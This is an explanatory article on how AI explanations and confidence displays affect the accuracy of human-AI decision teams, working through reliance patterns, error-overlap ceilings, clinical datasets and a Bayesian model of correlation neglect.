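# How AI explanations change the accuracy of human-AI teams, and how to test them before release

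## What has to be judged: team accuracy with and without the explanation

In AI-assisted decision-making, a person looks at a case, receives a recommendation from an AI system and then makes the final decision. Doctors use such systems to predict which patients will return to hospital, and judges use them to predict which defendants will reoffend. Many systems also display an explanation, meaning anything shown with the recommendation to indicate why the system made it. Researchers call the person and the AI together a human-AI team and usually judge the team by how often its final decisions are correct.

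During an operation, the anaesthetist watches for hypoxaemia, a fall in blood oxygen that can lead to cardiac arrest. *Explainable machine learning predictions to help anesthesiologists prevent hypoxemia during surgery* (Lundberg, Nair and colleagues, 2017) describes a system called Prescience that estimates the risk of hypoxaemia in the next five minutes. In one example, the screen shows odds 2.4 times the normal level and breaks that figure into factors. The patient's high body mass index multiplies the odds by 1.9, a low volume of air per breath by 1.4 and minor factors together by 1.2, while a normal pulse multiplies them by 0.75. The anaesthetist can act on this, for example by adjusting the volume of air per breath, or can decide that the estimate is wrong for this patient and ignore it.

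Suppose a hospital already has a version that shows only the risk, and someone must decide whether to release the version with the breakdown. That person must judge whether anaesthetists will make more correct decisions with the breakdown than without it once the tool is in daily use. Whether they like the breakdown and whether it accurately reflects the model's calculation are separate questions.

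### The measures, on 100 cases

In a hypothetical example, an anaesthetist makes a yes-or-no prediction at 100 moments during operations about whether the patient's oxygen will fall in the next five minutes. Working alone, she gets 70 right. The AI alone gets 80 right. She then sees the AI's recommendations without explanations. She accepts 72 of the 80 correct ones and rejects 8. Of the 20 wrong ones, she accepts 14 and rejects 6.

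*Team accuracy* is the share of cases in which the final decision, made with the AI's advice, is correct. Here it is 72 plus 6, or 78%. The doctor alone scored 70%, so this is *human augmentation*, which means the team is more accurate than the person alone. The AI alone would have scored 80%, so the team falls short of *complementary performance*, which requires it to beat both the person alone and the AI alone. In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) call complementary performance synergy and define it with two inequalities. If X is the truth, H the human's judgment, A the AI's and F the final decision, synergy holds when Pr(F = X) > Pr(A = X) and Pr(F = X) > Pr(H = X). Human augmentation requires only the second inequality.

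*Over-reliance* means accepting advice that is wrong. The doctor accepted 14 of the AI's 20 wrong recommendations, or 70%. *Under-reliance* means rejecting advice that is right, which she did in 8 of 80 cases, or 10%. *Error recovery* is the share of the AI's wrong recommendations on which the person still reaches the right answer, which for the doctor was 6 of 20, or 30%. In a yes-or-no task, anyone who rejects a wrong answer gets the right one, so over-reliance and error recovery add up to 100%. With more options, they can add up to less than 100%, because a person can reject the AI's wrong answer and choose another wrong one. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which tested people on visual puzzles and logic questions, therefore counted a recovery only when the participant both rejected the AI's wrong answer and picked the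 correct one.

Now add an explanation. The table compares the doctor's results without one to her results with two imaginary designs.

| What the doctor sees | Correct advice accepted (of 80) | Wrong advice corrected (of 20) | Team accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 72 | 6 | 78% |
| Recommendation and explanation A | 76 | 3 | 79% |
| Recommendation and explanation B | 74 | 9 | 83% |

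Explanation A makes the doctor more likely to accept the AI's advice, whether it is right or wrong. Accuracy rises by a point because the AI is usually right, but error recovery falls by half. Explanation B helps her tell good advice from bad, and the team reaches complementary performance. The first two rows both show human augmentation without complementary performance, so neither standard distinguishes them. Someone deciding whether to use an explanation also needs to compare the same team with and without it.

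These counts leave out what the doctor thought before she saw the advice. Of the 14 wrong recommendations she accepted in the first row, she may have been right about 5 at first and changed her mind because of the AI, and made the same mistake herself in the other 9. These two failures need different remedies. Recording her first judgment as well gives three entries for every case (first judgment, advice, final decision). Each can be right or wrong, so there are eight possible combinations, which Campagner and colleagues call reliance patterns. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that ten judged reliance from the advice and the final decision alone. Ten others used measures that count only the cases where person and AI at first disagreed. Counts based only on the advice and the final decision are enough to compute team accuracy,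 but they cannot show whether an explanation is leading people to abandon correct answers.

### Forms of explanation, and the plainer alternative

Prescience's breakdown is the most common kind of explanation, which scores each input by how much it pushed the model towards its output. For text, these explanations usually highlight words. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, Lai and Tan (2018) asked crowd workers to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones, with help from a simple model that gives every word a weight. The display highlighted the ten most heavily weighted words in each review, either in a single colour or in darker shades for heavier words. It did not show whether a word counted towards "genuine" or "fake", because that would have revealed the model's answer.

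In a follow-up study, *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, Lai, Liu and Tan (2020) gave all participants the same short training and compared one-colour highlights with two-colour ones, which marked words suggesting a genuine review in green and words suggesting a fake in red. One-colour highlights did not significantly improve accuracy over no help. Two-colour highlights raised it from about 60% to about 70%, and adding the model's verdict brought no further significant gain. Two-colour highlights are therefore probably best treated as an implicit recommendation.

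For images, the explanation can be a heatmap laid over the picture. Cohen and colleagues used occlusion sensitivity, which covers one part of the image at a time and measures how much the model's output changes. Other tools show similar past cases. Lai and Tan also tried showing the most similar genuine review and the most similar fake one beside the review in question.

Written rationales give reasons for the answer in sentences. They are useful when highlighting cannot show the reason, such as a contradiction between two statements. Language models now write many of them, as reasoning traces generated on the way to an answer, summaries of those traces, or justifications written separately afterwards. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that participants rated the separate justifications the most helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its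 answer, although the justifications had no part in producing it. The more convincing the explanations were, the worse participants became at spotting wrong answers. Asking users whether an explanation helped them therefore cannot replace counting how many of their decisions were correct.

A simpler alternative to an explanation is a confidence display, which shows the AI's stated probability that its answer is right but gives no reasons. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) worded theirs as a frequency: "The model's prediction is correct N times out of 10" on individuals similar to the one in question. The number is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that the model is right about eight times in ten when the display shows eight. Zhang and colleagues checked this for their models. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*,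 Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) found that their language model's raw scores were badly calibrated and had to correct them on separate data before displaying them.

Most models can produce a confidence score with almost no extra computation, and the score tends to be lower where the model errs. This makes the score a fair baseline for judging an explanation, and a harder one to beat than a recommendation alone. A general statement such as "this system is 87% accurate" is the same for every case, so it cannot help people tell good advice from bad, but it can still affect how often they follow the model. Lai and Tan found that participants followed the model more when told that its accuracy was 50%, which was chance level on that task, than when told nothing.

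### Why the early evidence misled

By 2020, a number of experiments seemed to have settled the question in favour of explanations, because people who received explained recommendations decided more accurately than people working alone. Bansal and colleagues reviewed these studies and added the AI's own score to the comparison. Three of their rows are below. The hypoxaemia figures are AUCs, which give the chance that a randomly chosen moment before an oxygen drop gets a higher risk estimate than a randomly chosen moment without one (0.5 is guessing).

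| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews (accuracy) | 51.1% | 87.0% | 74.6% |
| Predicting whether income exceeds $50,000 (accuracy) | 65% | 75% | 73% |
| Predicting hypoxaemia (AUC) | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.78 |

In every row, the team was more accurate than the person alone but less accurate than the AI alone. The other studies in the table with comparable figures, on loan defaults, nutrition and house prices, had the same result. Lundberg and colleagues had themselves noted that when anaesthetists moved their estimate away from Prescience's, they were more likely to be wrong than right.

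In such a setting, anything that makes people agree with the AI more often will look like an improvement. In the fake-review task, the person was right 51% of the time and the AI 87%. If a participant defers to the AI on ten more reviews in every hundred, picked at random, she can expect 8.7 correct answers on those ten instead of 5.1, without any insight into the model. Lai and Tan found that highlighting random words also raised the rate at which participants followed the model, to 73.4%, compared with 78.7% for the real heatmap. The real heatmap did better, so it carried some information, but part of the effect came from the mere presence of highlights. Zhang and colleagues separated correct from incorrect advice in the same data and observed that the explanations had raised acceptance of both.

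The rows also do not isolate the effect of the explanation. In the fake-review study, the 74.6% comes from participants who saw no explanation, only the model's verdict and a statement that the model was about 87% accurate. Participants scored 61.9% with the verdict alone and 72.5% with the verdict and a heatmap. The heatmap therefore added 10.6 points, a substantial gain but slightly less than the accuracy statement's 12.7. In the hypoxaemia study, anaesthetists saw either nothing from Prescience or the risk together with its breakdown. No group saw the risk alone, so the study can't show how much of the rise from 0.66 to 0.78 came from the breakdown.

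An experiment can measure the effect of an AI's answer separately from the effect of its explanation. Cohen and colleagues had 27 people solve visual puzzles in three steps: alone, then with the AI's answer, then with an explanation of that answer. Accuracy went from 37.0% to 49.8% and then to 48.8%. A before-and-after design that compared only the first and last steps would have shown a gain of almost twelve points from the explained advice and hidden the fact that all of it came before the explanation. The explanation did raise participants' confidence, from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale. With 27 people, the study could easily have missed a small effect of the explanation on accuracy.

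Bansal and colleagues ran new experiments with an AI about as accurate as the participants, so blindly agreeing with it would not improve their accuracy. The teams were more accurate than either the participants or the AI alone, but no more often with explanations than with a display of the AI's confidence.

### Which standard to apply

If an institution is free to let the AI decide alone, the right standard is complementary performance, meaning that the team does better than either the person or the AI alone. A website that filters fake reviews has no reason to pay people to work with the AI if they lower accuracy from 87% to 75%. Likewise, if the person does better alone than with the AI, the institution should drop the AI. Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues note in *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration* (2025) that much of the research showing gains over unaided people never compares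 the team with the AI alone. In studies that do, the team on average does worse than the better of its two members, according to the pooled figures in *AutoAnalysis* (2026).

The standard is hard to meet but achievable. Cohen and colleagues tested people on logic questions from a law school admission test, with help from an AI that got 60% right. Participants who saw the AI's answer with a written rationale scored 72.5%, while those who saw only the answer scored 48.5%. The groups had only 20 people each, but in this study the explanation raised team accuracy from below the AI's own to above it.

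In other settings, the AI is not allowed to decide alone. Lai and Tan cite a Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling that a risk score from the COMPAS software must not determine whether an offender goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. A judge has to decide, so the realistic choices are the judge alone, with a score, or with a score and an explanation. Human augmentation is then enough to justify the tool. In the hypothetical hospital, if policy requires a doctor to decide, the team's 78% accuracy is an improvement on the doctor's 70%, even though the AI alone would reach 80%.

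A team can meet the augmentation standard even if the person catches very few of the AI's mistakes, though catching them is usually why the law or the hospital requires a person there. In the example above, Explanation A raises accuracy from 78% to 79%, but the doctor corrects only 3 of the AI's 20 errors instead of 6. Bansal and colleagues call it "ethically fraught" to use explanations to lull experts into compliance where morals or law require their judgment. Where human augmentation is the standard, it makes sense to also set a minimum for error recovery.

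*Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) shows that complementary performance also has gaps as a measure. It is purely relative, so a person who is right 40% of the time and an AI that is right 45% of the time achieve it by reaching 50% together, an accuracy no hospital would accept. It treats a gain of one point the same as a gain of fifteen, and ignores the time and effort the gain took. An overall gain can also hide a loss for one group of patients.

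Plain accuracy counts a missed oxygen drop and a false alarm as one error each, but few anaesthetists would weigh them equally. Ferrario and colleagues note that the definition works equally well with other measures of loss. A hospital that considers a missed episode ten times as bad as a false alarm can therefore count it as ten errors and compare the doctor, the AI and the two versions of the tool in the same way.

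## Count where human and AI errors coincide

A person who chooses between her own answer and the AI's can be right only when at least one of the two is right. A hospital can measure how often that happens before anyone designs an explanation. It needs a set of cases with known outcomes, the AI's answer to each, and a doctor's answer to each, given without seeing the AI's.

### The joint error table and the ceiling

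The anaesthetist in the earlier example gets 70 of 100 predictions right alone, and the AI gets 80 right. Suppose both are wrong on 9 cases. The anaesthetist is then right on the other 11 of the AI's 20 errors, and the AI is right on the other 21 of her 30 errors. Both are right on the remaining 59 cases. A second anaesthetist also gets 70 right alone, but she and the AI are both wrong on 18 cases.

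| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First doctor right | 59 | 11 |
| First doctor wrong | 21 | 9 |
| Second doctor right | 68 | 2 |
| Second doctor wrong | 12 | 18 |

If a team always picks either the doctor's answer or the AI's, its accuracy can't exceed the share of cases on which at least one of them is right. That share is 91% for the first doctor and 82% for the second. The second doctor could therefore add at most two points to the AI's 80%, and only by identifying the two cases where she is right among the 14 on which they disagree. Even a perfect explanation could not raise her team's accuracy above 82% by helping her choose between the answers.

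Individual accuracies say little about the ceiling. A person who is right 70% of the time and an AI that is right 80% of the time can share anything from none to all 20 of the AI's errors, so the ceiling can lie anywhere between 80% and 100%. Multiplying the two error rates gives 6% shared errors and a ceiling of 94%, but only if the errors are statistically independent. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, use the general relation:

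Pr(both wrong) = e_H × e_A + ρ × √(e_H(1 − e_H) × e_A(1 − e_A))

Here e_H and e_A are the error rates of the person and the AI, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. In the example, ρ is about 0.16 for the first doctor and 0.65 for the second. Some cases are hard for both people and AI, so assuming independent errors will often make the estimated ceiling too high.

A small sample gives only a rough estimate of the ceiling. Nine shared errors in 100 cases give a 95% confidence interval of about 4% to 16% for the true rate, which puts the first doctor's ceiling between about 84% and 96%.

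The ceiling applies only when the team always chooses one of its members' answers. Ferrario (2026) proves in *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* that such a team cannot do better than picking the better answer on each case, whatever the task. To exceed the ceiling, the team must reach an answer that neither member gave. Hemmer and colleagues imagine a radiologist who suspects a malignant tumour and an AI that finds no cancer. If the AI's highlighted regions and the patient's history together point to a benign tumour, the radiologist can reach the correct diagnosis, which neither had given. A yes-or-no question has no third answer, so the team can exceed the ceiling only if the person rejects some answers that she and the AI share.

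Hemmer and colleagues separate these two routes in an invented example with 25 cases. Working alone, the AI gets 13 cases wrong and the person gets 15 wrong, and 5 cases are on both lists. Always choosing the correct answer when either had it would therefore remove 8 of the AI's 13 errors. The team removes only 3 of those 8. It also solves 3 of the 5 cases that both got wrong, but gets 2 cases wrong that the AI had right, so it finishes with 9 errors.

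### Eight reliance patterns

The joint table describes the person and the AI before the person sees any advice. Adding her final decision splits each of the table's four cells in two, giving eight reliance patterns. Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2023), in *AI Shall Have No Dominion*, systematised these patterns to measure how far an AI dominates a person's judgment. Each pattern is usually written as three digits, for the person's first judgment, the AI's advice and the person's final decision, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong. In pattern 101, for example, the person was right, the AI was wrong and the person kept her answer.

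The table below applies the notation to the first anaesthetist and the three displays from the earlier example. It assumes that she always keeps her answer when the AI gives the same one.

| Pattern | What happened | Recommendation only | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | Both right, final decision right | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| 110 | Both right, final decision wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |
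| 011 | Only the AI right, she switched | 13 | 17 | 15 |
| 010 | Only the AI right, she kept her answer | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| 101 | Only she right, she kept her answer | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| 100 | Only she right, she switched | 5 | 8 | 2 |
| 001 | Both wrong, final decision right | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 000 | Both wrong, final decision wrong | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| | Correct final decisions | 78 | 79 | 83 |

The results differ between displays only in the four middle rows, where she and the AI disagree. With explanation A, she corrects four more of her own errors than with the bare recommendation, but abandons three more correct answers. With explanation B, her results improve in both kinds of disagreement, but the team still falls eight cases short of its ceiling of 91.

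### When the team beats both of its members

Campagner and colleagues use the patterns to state exactly when a team achieves complementary performance. Their simplest result concerns a person who never departs from an answer that she and the AI share, as in the table. Her team beats both members if and only if two conditions hold:

- *Human correction.* When she keeps her own answer against the AI's, she is right more often than wrong: Pr(101) > Pr(010).
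- *Algorithmic correction.* When she gives up her own answer for the AI's, the switch is right more often than wrong: Pr(011) > Pr(100).

The team's decisions differ from the AI's only where the person overrules it, so the team's accuracy minus the AI's is the share of cases with a correct overruling, Pr(101), minus the share with a mistaken one, Pr(010). Likewise, the team's decisions differ from the person's first judgments only where she switches, so the team's accuracy minus hers is the share of cases with a correct switch, Pr(011), minus the share with a mistaken one, Pr(100). Complementary performance means that both differences are positive.

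With the recommendation alone, the anaesthetist overrules the AI correctly 6 times and mistakenly 8 times, so the team scores two cases below the AI. She switches to the AI's answer correctly 13 times and mistakenly 5 times, so the team scores eight cases above her own score. With explanation B, she overrules the AI correctly 9 times and mistakenly 6 times, and the team scores three cases above the AI. If the AI is more accurate than the person, only human correction needs checking, because a team that beats the AI also beats the person. If the person is more accurate, only algorithmic correction needs checking.

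Good judgment about individual disagreements does not guarantee that these conditions hold. With the recommendation alone, the anaesthetist accepts the AI's advice in 13 of the 21 cases where only the AI is right, and keeps her own answer in 6 of the 11 where only she is right. She settles most disagreements of each kind correctly, but the team still does worse than the AI alone. Because the AI is right in more of the disagreements, she wrongly overrules it more often (8 cases) than she rightly does (6). Campagner and colleagues define appropriate reliance as getting most disagreements of each kind right, and show that it implies complementary performance only under further conditions. A test report that gives reliance rates without the underlying counts can therefore mislead.

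People do sometimes abandon an answer that the AI has just confirmed. The general version of the result, Theorem 4 in the paper, allows for this. The team achieves complementary performance if and only if

Pr(101) − Pr(010) > Pr(110) − Pr(001), and

Pr(011) − Pr(100) > Pr(110) − Pr(001).

The right-hand side is the net loss from giving up shared answers, which is the correct ones given up minus the wrong ones given up. The net gain from overruling the AI and the net gain from switching to its answer must each exceed that loss. If the person gives up wrong shared answers at least as often as correct ones, the right-hand side is zero or negative, and the two simpler conditions are again sufficient.

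Theorem 4 rearranges the definitions of accuracy, so it holds for any set of counts. It is useful for diagnosis because two teams with the same low accuracy may have different patterns of errors, and an explanation that helps one team could harm the other.

### Seven clinical datasets

Campagner and colleagues applied these conditions to data from earlier studies in which clinicians made one diagnosis alone and another with an AI's advice. The ceilings in the table follow from the published counts.

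| Dataset | Person | AI | Team | Ceiling | Kept own answer: rightly / wrongly | Switched to AI: rightly / wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 95% | 202 / 238 | 46 / 21 |
| ECG | 59% | 70% | 66% | 80% | 71 / 102 | 71 / 12 |
| Spinal X-ray | 79% | 78% | 88% | 95% | 45 / 9 | 38 / 5 |
| Endoscopy, bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% | 93% | 410 / 649 | 376 / 75 |
| Endoscopy, inflammatory lesions | 78% | 81% | 80% | 90% | 336 / 350 | 184 / 61 |
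| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 95% | 494 / 345 | 174 / 141 |
| Colorectal endoscopy | 77% | 73% | 80% | 87% | 954 / 251 | 827 / 540 |

Three of the seven teams achieved complementary performance: spinal X-ray, ulcerative colitis and colorectal endoscopy.

In the knee study, 12 radiologists looked for abnormalities in MRI scans. The radiologist and the AI were both wrong in only 83 of 1,548 decisions, so the ceiling on team accuracy was 94.6%. The radiologists disagreed with the AI 507 times and ended with the right answer in 248 of those cases, or 49%. When they kept their own answer in a disagreement, they were right 202 times and wrong 238 times, which left them 36 correct answers behind the AI. When they agreed with the AI, they abandoned 11 correct answers and only one wrong one, a net loss of 10 more. The team therefore made 1,196 correct decisions, 46 fewer than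 the AI's 1,242.

The colorectal data come from *Experimental evidence of effective human–AI collaboration in medical decision-making* (Reverberi, Rigon and colleagues, 2022). Twenty-one endoscopists watched 504 video clips of lesions and judged whether each was an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous. The endoscopist and the AI were both wrong in 1,371 of 10,580 decisions, about twice as many as if their errors had been independent. The ceiling was therefore 87.0%, well below that of the knee study. The team was still more accurate than either member alone, because the endoscopists resolved 69% of their disagreements with the AI correctly. When they kept their own answer, they were right almost four times as often as they were wrong.

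They managed this without any explanation. The device updated its verdict as the video played, and the endoscopists seem to have treated a steady verdict as a confident one. Their ratings of the AI's confidence tracked how often it was right. When they had disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer 89% of the time if they rated its confidence very high, and 28% of the time if they rated it very low.

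The colorectal team's margin over the AI depends on how testers score cases where the device gives no clear answer. The 73% figure counts an output as an error if an endoscopist read it as uncertain or did not notice it. Without those outputs, the AI was right 84.9% of the time. When Reverberi and colleagues had an algorithm read the device's output instead, and again counted "uncertain" as wrong, the AI scored 79.3%, about a point below the team. If an AI can abstain, testers need to decide how to score abstentions before they fill in the joint table. The rule should match what would happen to the patients in those cases if the AI worked alone.

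The spinal X-ray study requires the general theorem because the orthopaedists sometimes abandoned answers they shared with the AI. They gave up 16 correct shared answers and 10 wrong ones, a net loss of 6 cases. Where they and the AI disagreed, their net gain was 36 cases from overruling the AI and 33 from switching to its answer. Both gains exceed the loss of 6, so the team got 30 more of the 288 cases right than the AI alone and 27 more than the orthopaedists alone.

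#### The "dominance trap"

In all four datasets without complementary performance, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians and human correction failed. Algorithmic correction held in all seven datasets. Campagner and colleagues call the failures a "dominance trap". They argue that a strong AI can discourage experts from intervening, so the experts no longer catch its errors.

The counts better fit a different explanation, that clinicians in the four failed datasets fell short of the AI mainly because they overruled it too often. When the AI contradicted them, clinicians whose first answer was right kept it 85% to 91% of the time. When the AI was right and they were wrong, they took its advice only 16% to 41% of the time. *Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026), which shares some authors with the seven-dataset analysis, also found a strong "self-anchoring bias"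 in knee MRI decisions. Its index, which compares the odds of wrongly keeping one's own answer with the odds of rightly switching, was 6.94, where 1 would mean no bias.

A more accurate AI also makes human correction harder, even if people behave exactly as before, because it leaves fewer cases in which overruling it would be right and more in which overruling it would be wrong. A designer who took the knee result as evidence of deference might build an explanation to make radiologists more sceptical of the AI, even though they had already rejected 238 of the 284 correct recommendations that could have saved them from an error.

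#### How far the datasets can be trusted

The tasks, clinicians and AIs all differed across the seven datasets, so comparing them cannot show that a stronger AI caused the failures. Five of the seven studies, including all four failures, used a simulated AI, whose errors may not fall on the same cases as a real model's. In the knee study, the radiologists' and the AI's errors were close to independent, but a hospital should not expect the same of its own model. Some counts also do not match the stated designs. For example, seven orthopaedists and 12 images would give 84 decisions, but the X-ray column holds 288.

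The knee result also conflicts with the original study. *Rams, Hounds and White Boxes* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2023) reported that radiologists who judged first reached 84% to 85% accuracy with the AI's answer alone, above the AI's 80%. With a heatmap added, they reached 73% to 80%, although the difference was not significant with 12 readers. The later analysis gives a single set of counts and a team accuracy of 77%, so it cannot show whether the heatmaps changed how the radiologists settled disagreements. Anyone testing an explanation needs a separate table of patterns for each version of the display.

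Asking people to record a first judgment may also change the result. In the ECG study, Cabitza and colleagues randomly assigned readers either to record a diagnosis before seeing the AI's or to see the AI's immediately. The first group's final accuracy was 63% to 69%, depending on expertise and whether they had seen an explanation, and the second group's was 82% to 83%. Results from people who had to record a judgment first may therefore misrepresent how people perform with a tool that shows its advice immediately.

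One way round this is to collect the unaided judgments in a separate session. Reverberi and colleagues did this at least two weeks before the endoscopists saw the same clips with advice. But people do not always give the same answer twice, so some answers would have changed between sessions without any AI, and the patterns can't be used to distinguish these changes from the ones the advice caused.

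### Where different errors come from

When the ceiling is low, the team needs a different human-AI pair rather than a better explanation, so it helps to know why some pairs make different mistakes. Hemmer and colleagues trace the difference to two sources and ran an experiment on each. The person and the AI may have different information. For example, a radiologist can talk to the patient, while the AI has learned from far more scans than she will see. Or they may have the same information but differ in what they can do with it.

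In the first, people estimated the prices of 15 houses with help from a model that used each house's address, size and number of rooms. Half the participants saw the same data as the model, and the others also saw a photograph, which the model did not have. The figures below are average errors, so lower is better, and they cover the 101 people who remained after exclusions.

| | Without photograph | With photograph |
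|---|---|---|
| Person alone | $251,282 | $200,510 |
| AI alone | $163,080 | $163,080 |
| Team | $160,095 | $148,009 |
| Closer of the two estimates on every house | $120,085 | $101,110 |

The last row is the equivalent of the ceiling for a numerical task. The photograph improved the figure in that row by about $19,000, and the team's own error fell by about $12,000. Only participants with photographs beat the model by a statistically significant margin.

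The second experiment changed the AI's abilities. Participants sorted 15 distorted pictures into 16 categories such as dog, car and airplane. Working alone, they were wrong about 30% of the time. One group worked with an ordinary image classifier. The other worked with a classifier trained partly on people's answers, to make it better at pictures that people find hard. Each classifier got 4 of the 15 pictures wrong (26.7%).

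With the ordinary classifier, the person and the AI were both wrong 20.3% of the time, which puts the ceiling on team accuracy at 79.7%. With the complementary classifier, they were both wrong 1.9% of the time, and the ceiling rose to 98.1%. Team accuracy rose from 75.3% to 85.4%, although nobody received an explanation of the AI's answers and neither the AI's accuracy on these pictures nor the participants' unaided accuracy had materially changed.

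The gain came partly from the choice of pictures. Hemmer and colleagues picked 15 pictures on which the two classifiers were equally accurate, but on the full test set the complementary classifier was wrong 33.75% of the time and the ordinary one 26.66%. In practice, a hospital might have to accept a less accurate model to get one whose errors differ from its doctors'. It would then need to check that its doctors make more accurate decisions with that model than with the ordinary one.

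The house-price experiment changed only what the person knew. How much the AI's agreement should reassure her also depends on the evidence overlap, which is how much of the AI's evidence she already has. Counting the same evidence twice is called correlation neglect.

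## Check whether the person and the AI use the same evidence

Suppose a disease affects one person in 1,000. A doctor reading scans flags 70% of the patients who have it and 1% of those who do not. Among 100,000 patients, she flags 70 of the 100 who are ill and 999 of the 99,900 who are healthy, so a flagged patient has a 6.5% chance of being ill. Suppose an AI with the same two rates also reads the scans. If its errors are independent of hers, both will flag 49 ill patients and about 10 healthy ones, so a patient flagged by both has an 83.1% chance of being ill. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) uses these figures to show how informative two weak signals can be when combined.

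But the AI may read the same scan, pick up the same features and flag exactly the same patients as the doctor. Its flag then adds no information, and the chance of illness is still 6.5%. A doctor who treats the two flags as independent will believe it is 83.1%.

Double-counting can also lead her to a wrong answer. Suppose she has 100 pieces of evidence about a case and the AI has 30, of which she already has 27. The evidence overlap is 27 out of 30, or 0.9, and the AI adds only three new pieces. If she adds the AI's conclusion to her own as though all its evidence were new, she counts those 27 pieces twice. If they are misleading, they can then outweigh the other 73, which would otherwise have led her to the right answer.

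### A model of capability, overlap, awareness and trust

In *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026), Kong, Lyu and colleagues at MIT and Northwestern University work out when this does more harm than good. They consider a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely before any evidence is seen. Each piece of evidence, or cue, has a log-likelihood ratio, which is the logarithm of how many times more likely the cue is if the answer is yes than if it is no. A positive value favours yes and a negative one favours no. The cues follow normal distributions across cases and are independent of each other once the true answer is fixed. The person adds up these values for her cues to get ℓ_H, and the AI does the same for its own to get ℓ_A.

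Four quantities then determine how well the team does:

- *Capability* (τ_H for the person, τ_A for the AI) is the number of cues multiplied by how informative each one is. Either of them, deciding alone, is right with probability Φ(√(τ/2)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A capability of 1 gives 76.0% and a capability of 0.3 gives 65.1%.
- *Evidence overlap* (λ) is the share of the AI's cues that the person already has.
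- *Awareness* (α) is the fraction of the overlap that she allows for. At 0 she treats the AI's evidence as entirely new, and at 1 she corrects for the overlap in full.
- *Trust* (β) multiplies the weight she gives the AI. At 1 she takes its evidence at face value, below 1 she discounts it, and above 1 she exaggerates it.

She answers yes if the weighted sum w_H × ℓ_H + w_A × ℓ_A is positive. The weights are:

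w_H = (τ_H − αλτ_A) / (τ_H − α²λ²τ_A)

w_A = β × τ_H(1 − αλ) / (τ_H − α²λ²τ_A)

With full awareness and a trust of 1, these are the best possible weights, and the team is at least as accurate as either member. If she ignores the overlap, her own evidence gets a weight of 1 and the AI's gets a weight of β, however much of it she already had. For any weights, the team's accuracy is:

Φ( (w_H τ_H + w_A τ_A) / √(2(w_H² τ_H + w_A² τ_A + 2 w_H w_A λ τ_A)) )

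The numerator measures how strongly the combined evidence points to the truth, and the denominator measures how much that evidence varies by chance. The last term under the root is the extra variation from shared cues, which grows with the overlap between the person's evidence and the AI's.

### Where the team, the person or the AI does best

For a person who ignores overlap entirely, Kong and colleagues derive two thresholds for the AI's capability:

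lower threshold = τ_H × (β + 2λ − 2) / β

upper threshold = τ_H × (2β − 1 + √((2β − 1)² + 8βλ)) / (4βλ)

Below the lower threshold, the person does best without the AI, a region Kong and colleagues call impairment. Between the thresholds, the team does best (complementarity). Above the upper threshold, the AI does best alone (automation), because the way the person handles its evidence lowers accuracy more than her own evidence raises it. The lower threshold is positive only if the overlap exceeds 1 − β/2, so when trust (β) is 1, the AI can make her less accurate only if she already has more than half of its evidence.

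The table below applies the formulas to a person with a capability of 1, who is right 76.0% of the time when working alone. Her trust is 1, and she ignores the overlap, which is 0.9.

| AI capability | AI alone | Team | Most accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 58.8% | 75.4% | Person |
| 0.3 | 65.1% | 75.1% | Person |
| 1.0 | 76.0% | 76.6% | Team |
| 1.1 | 77.1% | 76.9% | AI |

The AI with a capability of 0.3 lowers the team's accuracy more than the weaker one does because it gives her more shared evidence to count twice. As capability rises, the new evidence starts to offset the double counting, and the team matches the person's accuracy at 0.80. The upper threshold, where the AI alone matches the team, is 1.07. The team is therefore the best choice only if the AI alone would score between about 73.6% and 76.8%.

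These effects are small. At this overlap and a trust of 1, no AI could lower her accuracy by more than about 0.9 points. An experiment would need roughly 34,000 decisions in each group to have a good chance of detecting a loss of that size. If her trust rises to 2, the AI with a capability of 0.3 lowers her accuracy to about 73.4%, a more noticeable loss.

The losses are small because double-counting usually makes the person surer of the answer she would have given anyway. Double-counting does more harm when her action depends on how sure she is. For example, a doctor might start a risky treatment at an 83.1% chance of illness but not at 6.5%.

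WebWire's press release on the work, *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively*, overstates the result by saying that with high overlap and strong correlation neglect "the team will perform worse than either would on their own". In the model, the team can score lower than the person alone, but in those cases it still scores higher than the AI alone. For example, when the AI's capability is 0.3, the team scores 75.1% and the AI alone scores 65.1%.

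### What the model implies for explanations

Kong and colleagues did not test explanations. They assume that all of the AI's evidence reaches the person, whether as an answer, a probability or a written explanation. So in their model, an explanation can change only how much the person trusts the AI or how aware she is that her evidence overlaps with the AI's. What follows is an inference from the model.

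Suppose an explanation makes people trust the AI more but gives them no new evidence. The table shows the team's accuracy at three levels of trust, again for a person who is right 76.0% of the time alone and ignores the overlap between her evidence and the AI's. It compares a weak AI whose evidence is mostly the same as hers with an AI that is stronger than she is and has mostly new evidence.

| Trust | Weak AI (capability 0.3, overlap 0.9) | Strong AI (capability 2, overlap 0.1) |
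|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 76.0% | 83.1% |
| 1 | 75.1% | 87.5% |
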